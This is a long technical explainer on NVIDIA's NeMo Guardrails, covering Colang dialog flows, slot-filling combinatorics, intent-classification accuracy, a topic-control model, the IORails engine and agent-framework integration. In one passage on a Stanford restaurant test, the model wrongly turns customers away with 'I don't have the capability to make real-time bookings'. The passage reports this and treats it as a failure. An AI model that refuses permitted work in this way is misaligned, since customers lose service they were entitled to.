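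The first row comes from *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), which compares commercial and open-source filters. The second comes from NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, which used 215 test interactions, about a tenth of them longer than one exchange. In NVIDIA's test, the checks, including a trained topic classifier, raised the share of policy violations detected from 75% to 98.9%. The delay Liu measured was too small to distinguish from chance, but the checks used 65% more tokens.

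None of these times can be used to estimate the delay that dialog rails cause. Liu's setup also made three LLM calls per message, but it used them to check the input, write the reply and check the output, not to label the message or choose a step. The only published timings for dialog rails with a model newer than those of 2023 seem to be the two GPT-4o mini examples in NVIDIA's guide, each of which covers a single message.

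Developers can measure current accuracy with NVIDIA's evaluation program, which runs on any Colang 1.0 application that has example messages. The command `nemoguardrails evaluate topical` holds back some of the examples and scores the LLM on them, with settings for the number of examples per canonical form and the similarity threshold. The bank in the earlier example would learn more by testing with real customers' messages, including some that no flow covers, and by checking separately that `check_identity` runs when it should.

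## Why does the specification get harder as a task gains steps?

NVIDIA's accuracy tests cover only one message, but most tasks take several. To book a table, a chatbot needs four details, called slots, from the customer: the restaurant, the date, the time and the party size. Some customers write "I'd like to book a table" and wait for questions. Others give everything in one sentence, or give two details and later change one of them. A developer using Colang has to make the chatbot respond sensibly to all of these customers, and the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of slots.

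### Counting the conversations

The chatbot either has or lacks the detail for each slot, so four slots give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible dialogue states.

There are more ways to get from knowing none of the details to knowing all four. If each message supplies one detail, the customer can give them in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different orders.

Customers also give several details at once, as in "a table for four on Friday". All the possible conversations, including these, can be counted by what the opening message contains. If it contains one detail (four choices), the same method gives 13 ways to fill the remaining three slots. If it contains two details (six choices), there are three ways to fill the remaining two. If it contains three details (four choices), there is one way to finish, and there is one conversation in which it contains all four. The total is 4 × 13 + 6 × 3 + 4 × 1 + 1 = 75.

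Now suppose the restaurant also wants a phone number and a seating preference.

| What the author might have to cover | Four slots | Six slots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combinations of known and missing details | 16 | 64 |
| Orders, with one detail per message | 24 | 720 |
| Orders, with one or more details per message | 75 | 4,683 |

Adding two slots multiplies the number of combinations by four and the figure in the last row by 62. Even these figures assume that every message supplies something new. If the customer may also open with a bare "I'd like to book a table", the 75 sequences become 150, because each can occur with or without that opening.

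They also assume that the customer cooperates. According to *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024), users of real chatbots cancel, break off to do something else, ask for more information, say "just one moment", correct an earlier answer, or write something too vague to act on. The researchers work for Rasa, which makes software for building chatbots.

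Corrections alone add many possible conversations. In each of the 24 orders with one detail per message, the customer has one detail to correct after the first message, two after the second, and so on up to four, which gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 possible corrections. That makes 240 more conversations with just one correction each. A customer can also cancel at any point, or ask whether the terrace is heated. If the author treats every order of details as a separate branch, there are 65 such points, including the one before the first detail. Customers can ask any number of side questions, so the number of possible conversations is unlimited.

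Developers have long met this problem in dialogue trees, where they write out each turn and each reply. Joshi, Liu and colleagues at Stanford University (2024) consider it infeasible to cover all the paths, because their number grows exponentially. Their paper, *LLM-Based Open-Domain Integrated Task and Knowledge Assistants with Programmable Policies*, presents a different kind of specification, called Genie.

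### One rule in place of most paths

The chatbot can ask the same next question regardless of the order in which the details arrived. If it knows the restaurant and the date, it should ask for the time, whichever of the two the customer mentioned first. So the author can replace most of the paths with one rule: store every detail in the customer's message, then ask for the first slot that is still empty.

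The rule reduces the 16 combinations to five next steps.

| First missing slot | Combinations it covers | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant | 8 | Ask which restaurant |
| Date | 4 | Ask for the date |
| Time | 2 | Ask for the time |
| Party size | 1 | Ask how many people |
| None | 1 | Read back the booking and ask for confirmation |

A fifth slot would double the number of combinations, but the author would only have to add it to the list and write one more question.

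Most of the customer's detours need little extra work either. If the customer changes Friday to Saturday, the date slot gets a new value and the next question stays the same. If the customer asks about the terrace, the chatbot answers and applies the rule again, which returns it to the question it was asking before. Cancellation takes one more rule, which applies at every point in the conversation. The chatbot also keeps the stored details through long detours. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for a course with a letter grade and four units, looks at 15 courses, and picks one. The assistant should enrol the student without asking about grades and units again.

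Genie's policy follows this pattern, dealing with the user's own questions first and then asking for the first required detail that is still missing. Rasa's system works in a similar way. In the format that Bocklisch and colleagues describe, the restaurant booking would look roughly like this:

```
book_table:
  description: book a table at a restaurant
  steps:
    - collect: restaurant
    - collect: date
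    - collect: time
    - collect: party_size
    - action: make_booking
```

The developer also has to give each slot a data type and write the chatbot's questions. But the file contains no example messages from customers and no branches for corrections or cancellations. An LLM works out which slots a message fills, and Rasa handles common detours with default responses that work with every task.

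A specification grows with the number of items it lists, whether those are paths or slots, so how hard it is to write depends on the representation as well as the task.

A Colang flow describes a sequence of messages, so developers naturally write down paths through the conversation. NVIDIA chose this design deliberately. Rebedea and colleagues argue that flow charts, state machines and frame-based systems are poorly suited to the flexible conversations people expect from an LLM. A frame is a form with slots to fill, so their objection applies to the rule above. The objection makes sense for open-ended conversations, which have no form to complete, but bookings and many other tasks that companies want to automate do have one.

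Colang authors can still use the rule, since flows can store details in variables and test which ones are missing. NVIDIA recommends subflows for reusable logic such as form filling, but the author has to build the form by hand. NVIDIA's *Extract User-provided Values* shows how to do part of this for a flight booking. A line such as `$destination_city = ...`, with an instruction in the comment above it, makes the LLM extract the city from the customer's message. The example flow extracts the origin and destination and records "unknown" for a city the customer hasn't mentioned, but the author still has to write the part that asks for the missing city. NVIDIA lists limited support for this kind of extraction among the weaknesses of Colang 1.0.

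Some of the difficulty comes from the task itself and remains in any format. A restaurant might require a deposit for parties of more than eight, or open its terrace only in summer. If a customer changes the date, the chosen time may no longer be available, and the chatbot has to clear it and ask again. The author can write one rule for each condition as long as the conditions don't affect one another. When they interact, somebody has to decide what happens in each combination, and ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations. Joshi and colleagues needed two conditions for their restaurant assistant but 18 for an assistant that submits students' requests to a university.

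### Canonical forms that overlap

A restaurant's chatbot will probably need more than one flow, because customers also want to change or cancel bookings, join a waiting list or check whether a table is free. "Can you fit six of us in on Friday?" could be a booking request or a question about availability. "Could we make it eight?" could refer to the time or the size of the party.

Each new canonical form can overlap with any existing one. Ten forms make 45 pairs, and the 77 forms in NVIDIA's banking test make 2,926. Most pairs will cause no trouble, since a question about a lost card is unlikely to be mistaken for one about exchange rates, but whoever writes the specification has to consider them all to know which are safe.

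Bocklisch and colleagues describe the same problem in older chatbots. A developer may have created one intent for blocking a card and another for replacing it, but a customer who writes "I lost my wallet" could mean either. Once there are several hundred intents, developers also find it hard to remember what each one covers. Changing an intent can break parts of the chatbot that used to work, because the classifier then assigns some messages to different intents.

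This can happen in Colang too. The runtime gives the LLM only the five stored examples closest to the customer's message. If the restaurant adds a flow for questions about availability, examples such as "Do you have a table for two tonight?" may replace booking examples in the prompt. The LLM may then give some booking requests a different canonical form, so the booking flow won't start for them, even though nobody has edited it.

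Colang does avoid one of the weaknesses Bocklisch and colleagues point out. Older classifiers usually assign an intent to a message without using the rest of the conversation. The NeMo Guardrails prompt includes the conversation so far, so if the customer replies "eight", the LLM can use the chatbot's previous question to interpret it as a time or a number of people.

Flows in Colang 1.0 can also interfere with one another after they start. According to *What's Changed*, NVIDIA's comparison of the two Colang versions, all flows in Colang 1.0 are active by default. A customer can therefore cancel in the middle of a booking even if the booking flow has no cancellation branch. But a customer who is asked for a date and replies "Is Friday possible?" may accidentally start the availability flow. If both flows use the global variable `$date`, one can overwrite the other's value. The author also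 has to clear the variables between bookings. Otherwise, a flow that asks only for missing details could reuse the first booking's details for the second.

### How longer lists affect accuracy

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) reports how well an LLM distinguishes large numbers of intents. Rodrigues and Vas gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model, a list of intents without example messages. It chose correctly about 94% of the time from a list of 75 intents and 89% of the time from the full list of 150, so its error rate nearly doubled. Part of the increase may have arisen because the larger test also let the model answer that a message was out of scope, and it sometimes did so wrongly.

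RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on labelled messages, barely lost accuracy, scoring 96.8% with 75 intents and 96.0% with 150. But it can't recognise an intent that was absent from its training. The version trained on 75 intents scored 0% on messages from the other 75, while Claude needed only the new list of intents. This is a considerable advantage of using an LLM for a developer who keeps adding flows.

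The number of intents matters less than how clearly they differ. On a collection of flight enquiries with only 26 intents, Claude's accuracy was 84%, lower than its accuracy with 150 intents. Some of the 26 intents combine two requests, such as a flight and its fare, and Claude often answered with a plausible combination that wasn't on the list. gpt-3.5-turbo made similar errors in NVIDIA's banking test. Rodrigues and Vas suggest that a few examples in the prompt would probably reduce Claude's errors, and Colang includes such examples by design.

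Longer lists also make it harder to recognise requests that the chatbot doesn't cover. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports that a growing list hurts this ability more than it hurts accuracy on the listed intents. *Beyond the Known* (2024) tested ChatGPT on banking requests and found that it was best at spotting unfamiliar ones when the list had just five intents. As the list grew, ChatGPT assigned more of them to a listed intent. In a Colang chatbot, the equivalent error would start a flow unrelated to the customer's request.

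These studies tested the models on whole lists of labels, whereas Colang's search puts only five examples in the prompt, however large the file becomes, which should help. But the search picks the examples most similar to the message, and these may well belong to the forms that are easiest to confuse. If enough forms overlap, the right one may not be among the five.

One way to handle an unclear request is to have the chatbot ask what the user means. In an example from Bocklisch and colleagues, a user types only "card", and the assistant asks whether they want to freeze, unfreeze or cancel it. Their LLM can ask such questions for any set of tasks. A Colang 1.0 developer could define a canonical form for unclear requests about cards and write a flow that asks the question, but would have to anticipate which requests are likely to be unclear.

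### Errors over several turns

A chatbot that handles most messages correctly can still make a mistake in most conversations. In NVIDIA's banking test, text-davinci-003 got the next step right for 84% of messages when the test accepted similar wording. If each turn of a five-turn booking independently had the same chance of success, the probability of getting all five right would be 0.84⁵, or about 0.42.

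| Accuracy per turn | All 5 turns correct | All 10 turns correct | All 20 turns correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 84% | 42% | 17% | 3% |
| 94% | 73% | 54% | 29% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The middle row uses the 94% accuracy that Google's text-bison reached in NVIDIA's 2024 test. Accuracy that seems high for single messages is therefore poor for a 20-step procedure.

For a restaurant booking, 84% is probably too pessimistic. Once the chatbot has asked "What time would you like?", the reply "half past seven" is much easier to interpret than an opening message that could belong to any of 77 banking intents. But a single turn can involve several decisions by the LLM. In a simple Colang booking flow, the LLM makes nine decisions, because it names the opening request, then names each of the four answers and extracts a value from each. If each decision is 99% accurate, and again assuming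 independence, the chance that all nine are correct is 91%.

Real turns are unlikely to be independent. Some customers write less clearly, so errors will tend to cluster in their conversations and leave more conversations error-free than the table implies. Conversation length has the opposite effect. Joshi and colleagues report that LLMs often lose track of relevant details in longer conversations, then invent values or repeat questions. NVIDIA also warns that performance in Colang 1.0 degrades as events accumulate, though this may refer to speed.

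A conversation can also recover from a wrong step. Suppose the customer notices each error and gets one more try, also with an 84% chance of success. Each turn then succeeds about 97% of the time, and all five succeed in 88% of conversations. That is better than a chatbot with 94% accuracy per turn and no way to recover. But the customer can't see some errors, such as a wrong date in the chatbot's record. Reading the details back before making the booking would expose these.

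### Stanford's restaurant test

Joshi and colleagues tried to build the same four-slot booking with NeMo Guardrails. They wrote two programs, both in Colang 1.0, as the `define user` and `define bot` blocks show. NVIDIA removed these blocks in Colang 2.0.

Their fixed-order program asks for the restaurant, the date, the time and the number of people, in that order, and extracts one detail from each answer. It asks all four questions even if the opening message already contains some of the answers. Their loop program first tries to extract all four details from the opening message. It then has a loop for each slot, which repeats the question until the customer supplies the detail. For the date, the code looks like this, with the comments shortened:

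```
# Get the date, or None if there isn't one.
$date = ...

while not $date
  bot request what date
  user provide what date
  # Get the date, or None if there isn't one.
  $date = ...
```

The author has to repeat this code for the restaurant, the time and the number of people, changing the names each time. Each slot takes nine lines in the loop program and six in the fixed-order program, including the text of the question. Going from four slots to six would lengthen the loop program's slot code from 36 lines to 54. Colang didn't require the researchers to write out all 75 paths, and the code grows in proportion to the number of slots, but the author can make a mistake in any of the copies.

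The loops also don't fully implement the rule of asking for the first missing slot. They check the opening message for all four details, but each later answer for only one. If the chatbot asks for the date and the customer says "Friday at seven", the program stores Friday and then asks for the time. A customer can supply the four details in 150 ways, including those where the opening message contains none of them. Even if the LLM made no errors, the fixed-order program could handle only one of these without asking for something the customer had already provided. The loop program could handle 16, one for each combination of details in the opening message, and the general rule could handle all 150.

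The researchers tested both programs on four opening messages, ten times each, using the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Each message began "Hey I'd like to book" and continued as shown in the table.

| Rest of the message | Details still missing | Fixed-order program | Loop program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "a restaurant" | All four | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "Sanju's Bistro & Grill" | Date, time, party size | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
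| "Sanju's Bistro & Grill at 5 PM on 10/1" | Party size | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "a restaurant at 5 PM on 10/1" | Restaurant, party size | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A reply counted as successful if it continued the conversation and asked for at least one more detail. This criterion is lenient, since the chatbot didn't have to complete the booking or show that it had stored the details it already had. Even so, when the opening message contained any details, only 13 of the 60 runs succeeded.

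In the failed runs, the chatbot typically told the customer, "I don't have the capability to make real-time bookings", and suggested contacting the restaurant or using a booking service. Neither program contains this reply, so the LLM must have written it. Most likely, the LLM gave the opening message a canonical form that didn't start the booking flow, and the runtime then let the LLM choose the next step.

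The programs' examples may be part of the problem. The fixed-order program has only one example of a booking request, "I want to book a restaurant", instead of the recommended three. It is almost identical to the message that succeeded every time, but contains no name, date or time. NVIDIA provides three examples for its flight booking, and two of them mention cities. A few booking requests with details in them might have improved the results considerably, as might an instruction in the prompt telling the LLM that it can take bookings.

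If this explanation is right, most of the failures occurred before the slot-filling code could do anything. It would also explain why the loop program, despite its better logic, barely outperformed the fixed-order program, with 17 successes out of 40 against 16. The test is therefore weak evidence about the number of paths, but better evidence that a multi-step procedure depends on how the LLM interprets the opening message, however carefully the author has written the rest.

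Joshi and colleagues were presenting a competing system, so they had an interest in the outcome. They say the two programs were the best they could write, but NVIDIA's engineers might have written better ones. They give no scores for Genie on the same four messages. Ten runs per message are too few for precise rates, and GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date. A current model would probably recognise "I'd like to book Sanju's Bistro & Grill" as a booking request much more reliably.

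Joshi and colleagues also conclude that the toolkit cannot keep track of slots over several turns, which is too strong a claim. Their own loop program tracks the state in four variables, and the Colang chatbots that Shayanfar and colleagues tested on whole tasks chose the right next action more than half the time. Still, Joshi and colleagues are specialists in dialogue systems, and both their programs turned away most customers who mentioned a restaurant, date or time in their first message. NVIDIA's promise at launch that rules would be easy to write therefore looks optimistic even for a task with only four slots.

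## What did NVIDIA change after the first version?

In 2024, NVIDIA released the first versions of a rewritten Colang. It has also trained a small model to enforce a topic policy written in plain English, and built an engine that runs checks but not dialogue flows.

### What Colang 1.0 lacked

NVIDIA lists seven limitations of Colang 1.0. Two of them concern applications that do more than exchange text, such as game characters. The language has no constructs for voice or gestures, and a developer can't use it to make an avatar chat and change its posture at the same time.

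Colang 1.0 also can't run two actions at once or start several flows together. Each action blocks its flow until it finishes, which NVIDIA calls particularly troublesome when several input rails need to run in parallel. NVIDIA later made parallel rails possible without changing the language. According to its *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails*, setting `parallel: True` in the configuration file makes the older engine run independent rails at the same time.

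Colang 1.0 also has limited support for instructions in English, which go little beyond comments telling the LLM which detail to extract. The language has no formal description that fully states which programs are valid and what each one does, so a developer may have to run two flows to find out how they interact.

The remaining two limitations are in the runtime and matter most in long conversations. The runtime has no explicit state object (a single record of where the interaction stands), and its performance degrades as events accumulate. The sofa message in the bank example produced at least nine events, so twenty such messages would produce at least 180.

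NVIDIA doesn't list the main difficulties of the restaurant booking, which were that customers give their details in many different orders and that canonical forms overlap.

### The card-limit request in Colang 2.0

Here is the bank's card-limit flow in Colang 2.0, with one more step than the original. The flow for investment questions follows the same pattern and is left out.

```
import core
import llm

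flow main
  activate llm continuation
  activate raise card limit
  activate decline investment questions

flow user asked to raise card limit
  user said "Can you raise my card limit?"
    or user said "I need a higher limit on my credit card"
    or user said "My limit is too low, please increase it"

flow raise card limit
  user asked to raise card limit
  start LogRequestAction()
  $verified = await CheckIdentityAction()
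  if $verified
    bot say "What limit would you like?"
    user said something
    $limit = ..."The card limit the customer wants, as a whole number. Return 0 if they gave none."
    bot say "You'd like a limit of {$limit} pounds. Is that right?"
  else
    bot say "Please log in first, and then I can help with your limit."
```

NVIDIA removed the `define user` and `define bot` blocks, and canonical forms are now ordinary flows. By convention, developers use the past tense to name what the user does ("user asked") and the imperative to name what the bot should do ("bot say").

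In Colang 1.0, every flow is active from the start, so a reply like "Is Friday possible?" could trigger the wrong one. In Colang 2.0, the runtime begins with the `main` flow, which activates the others, so the developer chooses which flows can react and can see that choice in one place.

The drawback is that developers can now leave a flow inactive by mistake. According to NVIDIA's *Dialog Rails*, the runtime ignores a flow that no other flow activates or calls. If the bank's developer forgets the line `activate raise card limit`, the chatbot will probably still run, and the LLM will answer requests for a higher limit without any identity check. A flow for cancellations also needs its own line, whereas Colang 1.0 would have activated it automatically.

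The developer also has to activate the LLM, with `activate llm continuation`. Without this line, the chatbot responds only to the exact sentences in the file. With it, the LLM matches other wordings to the developer's flows and replies to messages that fit none of them. If a customer types one of the example sentences exactly, the runtime skips the LLM call, according to NVIDIA's *Make use of Large Language Models (LLM)*. Colang 1.0 in its normal mode calls the LLM even for an exact match.

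#### Flows that run side by side

Each activated flow monitors the stream of events and runs when its pattern matches. This suits rules that should hold throughout a conversation. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the bot offers a random fun fact when the user has been silent for 12 seconds. A bank could use the same construct to log out an inactive customer without adding a branch to every other flow.

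But the author now has to consider what happens when two flows react differently to the same message. NVIDIA's *More on Flows* describes this as a conflict that needs resolving. It also covers two more concepts the author has to learn, the interaction loop, which lets flows proceed independently, and the `override` marker, which determines which flow is used when two have the same name.

Variables are local by default, so two flows can each have a `$date` without overwriting the other's. To share a value between flows, an author must declare it with the keyword `global`.

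#### Actions that don't block

`await` makes the flow wait for an action to finish, and `start` doesn't. In the example, the chatbot needs the result of the identity check before it continues, but it can log the request in the background.

If a later step depends on an action begun with `start`, the author has to make the flow wait for the event that marks the action's end. NVIDIA's *Working with Actions* gives the example of a bot that should finish saying "Hello" before it waves. The flow has to match the finishing event by the action's ID, because another utterance could finish first. This will be familiar to programmers who have written event-driven software, but it is much more complex than the three-line rules in NVIDIA's 2023 announcement.

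#### Letting the model fill in a value

The three dots in `$limit = ...` are the generation operator. The runtime sends the English instruction that follows them to the LLM, along with the conversation, and stores the answer in the variable. A customer can write "3,000", "three grand" or "double what I have now, so three thousand" without the developer having to write a pattern for each.

This would shorten the Stanford loop program a little, since the instruction is now part of the statement instead of a comment above it. The author still has to write the logic for detecting a missing detail and asking for it. Colang 2.0's standard library has modules for timing and animated avatars, but NVIDIA lists none for filling in a form.

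The operator can also return the wrong value. NVIDIA warns that the developer has no explicit control over the format of the LLM's answer and that it will sometimes fail. It recommends specifying the format in the instruction and checking the result, for example with `is_str()`, which tests whether the value is text. In the card-limit flow, `user said something` accepts any message, including "Actually, forget it". The LLM should then return 0, and the bot will ask the customer to confirm a limit of 0 pounds. A finished version would need to check for this.

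The developer can also describe a whole flow in English and put the three dots where its steps would go. In the example in NVIDIA's *LLM Flows*, the developer instructs an assistant to talk about cars and politely decline everything else. NVIDIA introduces the technique by acknowledging, surely correctly, that a developer "will never be able to describe all the potential paths" of an interaction. But such a description is effectively a system prompt, and it works only as far as the LLM follows it.

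#### Keeping the state

In multi-turn conversations, the Colang 2.0 runtime returns a state object after processing each message, and the bank's software has to send it back with the next message. This gives the application an explicit record of an unfinished request, such as the flow waiting for a new limit. Developers have to write the code to store this record, and a bank would have to keep thousands of them separate.

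For a text chatbot, the main benefit of Colang 2.0 is that flows interfere with one another less. Developers still have to write out the steps of a procedure, and the language is now more powerful but harder to learn.

### A successor still in beta

NVIDIA shipped Colang 2.0 as an alpha in version 0.8 and as a beta in version 0.9. In the release notes for 0.9, reproduced in NewReleases' *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.9.0*, NVIDIA said Colang 2.0 would probably leave beta and become the default in version 0.11.0. NVIDIA has since released version 0.24.1, but its *Colang 2.0 Guide* still calls the language and its runtime a beta, and Colang 1.0 is still the default.

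It's hard to tell how much is still missing from Colang 2.0. NVIDIA says developers can't yet fully use the toolkit's library of ready-made rails with it, and some options, such as a log of which rails ran, don't work. In its 2024 notes, NVIDIA had promised to fix both by version 0.11.0. The first limitation may be out of date, because according to NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support*, as of late August 2026, all the built-in rails run under both versions of Colang.

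Model support may be a bigger worry. NVIDIA lists nine models that work with Colang 2.0 out of the box, and the newest are GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. For any other model, the developer has to write new prompt templates. NVIDIA may just not have updated the list, but a developer should test a current model before committing to Colang 2.0.

For developers moving an existing chatbot to Colang 2.0, NVIDIA supplies a command, `nemoguardrails convert`, that rewrites the syntax. It misses some edge cases, and NVIDIA's *Migrating from Colang 1 to Colang 2* tells developers to review every converted configuration by hand. Activation needs particular attention because a file can be valid Colang 2.0 and still leave a flow inactive.

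### A topic policy in plain English

To turn down investment questions in Colang 1.0, the bank's developer wrote a canonical form, three example messages, a reply and a flow. With NVIDIA's topic-control model, the developer can write "Help customers with their cards and accounts. Do not discuss investments" and add a few lines to the configuration file:

```
rails:
  input:
    flows:
      - topic safety check input $model=topic_control
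```

The same file must also name the model. For each message, the model receives the policy and the conversation so far, and returns "on-topic" or "off-topic". In the example in NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control*, the policy requires politeness and forbids talk of travel, so the model labels a question about the most popular beach in Barcelona "off-topic".

The idea comes from Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024), in *CantTalkAboutThis*. Several of them had worked on the original toolkit, yet they call rules in ordinary English "more accessible and intuitive" than its special-purpose language. They argue that too little of the data used to train LLMs to follow instructions had covered declining harmless but off-topic questions.

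To teach it, the team had LLMs write the training data. GPT-4 Turbo generated 60 scenarios in each of nine fields, such as health, travel and taxes, with detailed instructions for an assistant in each. An LLM then wrote two conversations per scenario that followed the instructions, 1,080 in all. It also wrote five "distractors" for each conversation, user messages meant to lead the assistant off its task, and selected where to insert them. For instance, after an assistant has booked a flight, the user asks how to get a pilot's licence. The team trained models to answer every distractor with a stock refusal.

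The researchers kept the banking conversations out of training and used them for testing. Machine-written distractors were fairly easy to spot, so two dialogue experts wrote 100 subtler ones for 20 of the banking conversations. For example, during a flight booking, a question about the best beaches near the traveller's destination is subtler than an abrupt request for a good book, and harder to refuse because it sounds like part of the same conversation.

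| Model | Expert-written distractors refused | Refusals that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.1% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3 (8B) with topic training | 81.0% | 96.4% |
| NVIDIA's 43B model with topic training | 94.9% | 80.3% |

The two trained models in the table learned from conversations and distractors generated by Mixtral, an open model. After training, the small Llama model refused four in five distractors, up from about one in six, and still answered 99.5% of the legitimate messages. NVIDIA's larger model refused more distractors, but a fifth of its refusals were mistaken.

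The 81% comes from only 100 distractors in one field, so it could be off by about eight points either way. It was also scored on a different model from the one NVIDIA now distributes. The distributed model builds on Llama 3.1 and labels the user's message, whereas the tested model wrote replies, which the researchers searched for phrases of refusal. NVIDIA publishes no score for the distributed model. It also lists banking among that model's nine training fields in one place but says elsewhere that banking was absent from training, so a bank can't be sure how well the test predicts its own results.

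GPT-4 Turbo is now a weak baseline. In Lei and colleagues' 2025 test, the best models refused nearly all the off-topic exam questions with only a system prompt, though such an abrupt change of subject should be easy to recognise.

#### What a label can't do

Sreedhar and colleagues also sorted the rules in their instructions by type, using GPT-4o for most of the labelling. About 55% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as telling a patient what to bring to an eye exam. Only about 2% named a forbidden subject, even though the project was about keeping assistants on topic.

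Topic control gives only limited help with procedure. If the policy requires an identity check first, the model can flag a customer who asks for a new limit too early, but it can't run the check, remember the result or ask the next question. In the expert-written test, over a quarter of the distractors broke a rule about the flow of the conversation, but Sreedhar and colleagues don't report how many of those the trained models caught. They found that nearly all models became easier to distract as conversations grew longer.

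Within its limits, the approach avoids some of the problems of a growing Colang file. The developer can forbid another subject by adding one sentence, without worrying that new example messages will crowd out those of another flow. The bank can drop its investment flow but still needs the one for card limits.

### An engine without dialogue

A topic check needs a policy and some messages, but no flow to determine what comes next, so it doesn't need the full Colang runtime. In version 0.21.0, NVIDIA added IORails, a faster engine that doesn't use the runtime.

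Each built-in check has a manifest that declares what information the check uses and what it may change. IORails reads the manifest, then calls the check's code directly. It can run several checks at once and validate tool calls, the model's requests to run other software. It has no dialog rails, retrieval rails or custom actions, and it keeps no record of the conversation between requests.

At first, IORails handled only NVIDIA's own checks for harmful content, topic and jailbreaks, and developers had to switch it on. Version 0.22.0 added replies that appear word by word and support for reasoning models. It also added "speculative generation", in which the LLM starts writing its reply while the input checks are still running. If the checks take 0.3 seconds and the reply 0.9, the customer waits about 0.9 seconds instead of 1.2. If a check blocks the message, the engine discards the reply,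 but the bank still pays for the text generated.

Speculative generation doesn't work with a rail that rewrites the message. If a rail masks account numbers, for example, the LLM would receive them before the rail had masked them. NeMo Guardrails therefore switches the feature off in that case and issues a warning.

#### How the library picks an engine

NVIDIA recommends that developers load their configuration through a class called `Guardrails`, which chooses the engine. It picks IORails if the configuration uses Colang 1.0, contains only input, output and tool checks that IORails can run, and doesn't rely on an LLM connection that the developer has supplied in code. Otherwise it uses the older engine, LLMRails, and writes the reason to a log. For the bank, this works out as follows:

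| The bank's configuration | Engine |
| --- | --- |
| Topic control and a harmful-content check | IORails |
| The same, plus the card-limit flow | LLMRails |
| The same checks, plus a fact check against the bank's documents | LLMRails |
| Any configuration in Colang 2.0 | LLMRails |

Adding a single dialogue flow therefore moves the whole chatbot to the older engine, and the bank loses speculative generation. A developer who depends on a feature of IORails can set `require_iorails=True`, so that the program stops with an error at startup instead of changing engines. The toolkit's ready-made server is an exception, since it uses LLMRails unless the operator changes a setting.

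The third row matters to anyone worried about a case like Air Canada's, because the fact check needs passages from the company's documents and IORails doesn't retrieve any.

#### How many checks IORails covers

Published figures on coverage differ, mostly because NVIDIA expanded the engine quickly in 2026. NVIDIA counts "surfaces", the separate places where a built-in rail can act. For example, a rail that masks personal data in both messages and replies has two surfaces.

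| Date of the documentation | Built-in rails | Surfaces | Surfaces on IORails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early July 2026 | not given | not given | 4 |
| Late August 2026 | 33 | 78 | 59 |
| Mid-November 2026 | 33 | 78 | 59 |
| Late November 2026 | 36 | 87 | 68 |

The July figure counts the safety checks NVIDIA listed at the time and leaves out tool validation. The last row comes from a later edition of NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support*. Its introduction gives 86 surfaces, 67 of them on IORails, but the entries in its list add up to 87 and 68.

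Six of the new surfaces check individual tool calls and their results. A bank could use one to block any transfer above a set amount, with a fixed formula that needs no LLM. NVIDIA deliberately limited these checks to IORails. If a configuration also contains something IORails can't run, such as a dialogue flow, the library raises an error, because neither engine can handle the combination. A bank that wanted both the card-limit flow and the transfer check would have to put them in separate configurations or enforce the maximum in its own transfer software.

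NVIDIA has been putting more effort into fast checks than into dialogue. None of the key features in its release notes for versions 0.21.0, 0.22.0 and 0.24.0 extends what a developer can express in Colang. This doesn't mean that dialog rails had failed or that NVIDIA is about to drop them. Input and output rails were already the most common kind, and they are easier to speed up. LLMRails still runs both versions of Colang, and NVIDIA still repairs dialog rails when newer models break them. For example, version 0.21.0 fixed an error that occurred when dialog rails used OpenAI's reasoning models, such as GPT-5.

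### Leaving the procedure to an agent framework

Many developers now build assistants as agents, in which an LLM works through a task by calling tools, often several times for one request. They tend to use a separate framework. One of the best known is LangGraph, where the developer lays out a process as a graph of steps and the framework tracks the state.

NVIDIA added support for LangGraph in version 0.17.0, in October 2025. According to the release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.17.0*, LangGraph handles state management, conditional routing and tool calling, while NeMo Guardrails handles safety. In 2023, NVIDIA offered Colang flows for choosing the next step. With this new division, the bank would write the identity check as a step in LangGraph and use NeMo Guardrails to screen inputs and outputs. The Red Hat tutorial by Etikala sets up a banking assistant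 this way.

In version 0.21.0, NVIDIA added a similar component for agents built with LangChain, a related framework. It runs input and output checks around every call to the model. An agent that calls its model five times to answer one customer runs both sets of checks five times, so a slow check delays an agent far more than it delays a simple chatbot. That may be one reason NVIDIA built IORails.

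NVIDIA also made LangChain optional for connecting to many models in version 0.22.0, released on 22 May 2026. It did so because many customers had asked to depend less on LangChain, according to the release text in GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026). They can still use the toolkit with an agent framework, but they no longer have to install one to run a few checks.

Moving the card-limit procedure into LangGraph lets the developer write it in ordinary Python and keep an explicit record of the state, but it doesn't shorten the procedure or reduce the number of conditions in it.

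## Can a language model write the Colang code?

A developer could ask an LLM to write a long procedure instead of writing it by hand. Shayanfar and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada built CoDial, which uses an LLM to turn a diagram of a task into a Colang 2.0 program. They want people who know a procedure but can't program, such as specialists in law or medicine, to be able to specify a chatbot. They first published CoDial in 2025 and presented a revised version at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

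### From a diagram to Colang

One of their test tasks is changing a ride that a customer has already booked. Its diagram has four boxes, or nodes:

```
[request]  name, booking number, change wanted
    |
[external action]  submit the change
    |-- "Success" --> [inform]  the ride has changed
    |-- "Failure" --> [inform]  the update didn't work
```

A request node lists the slots the chatbot needs, each with a data type and a few example values. It can also contain a rule in English, such as that a taxi booking needs either a departure or an arrival time, but not both. An external-action node calls other software. An inform node holds the text of a message, and one variant adds a question such as "Do you confirm the booking?" The arrows between nodes, called edges, can have conditions written in English.

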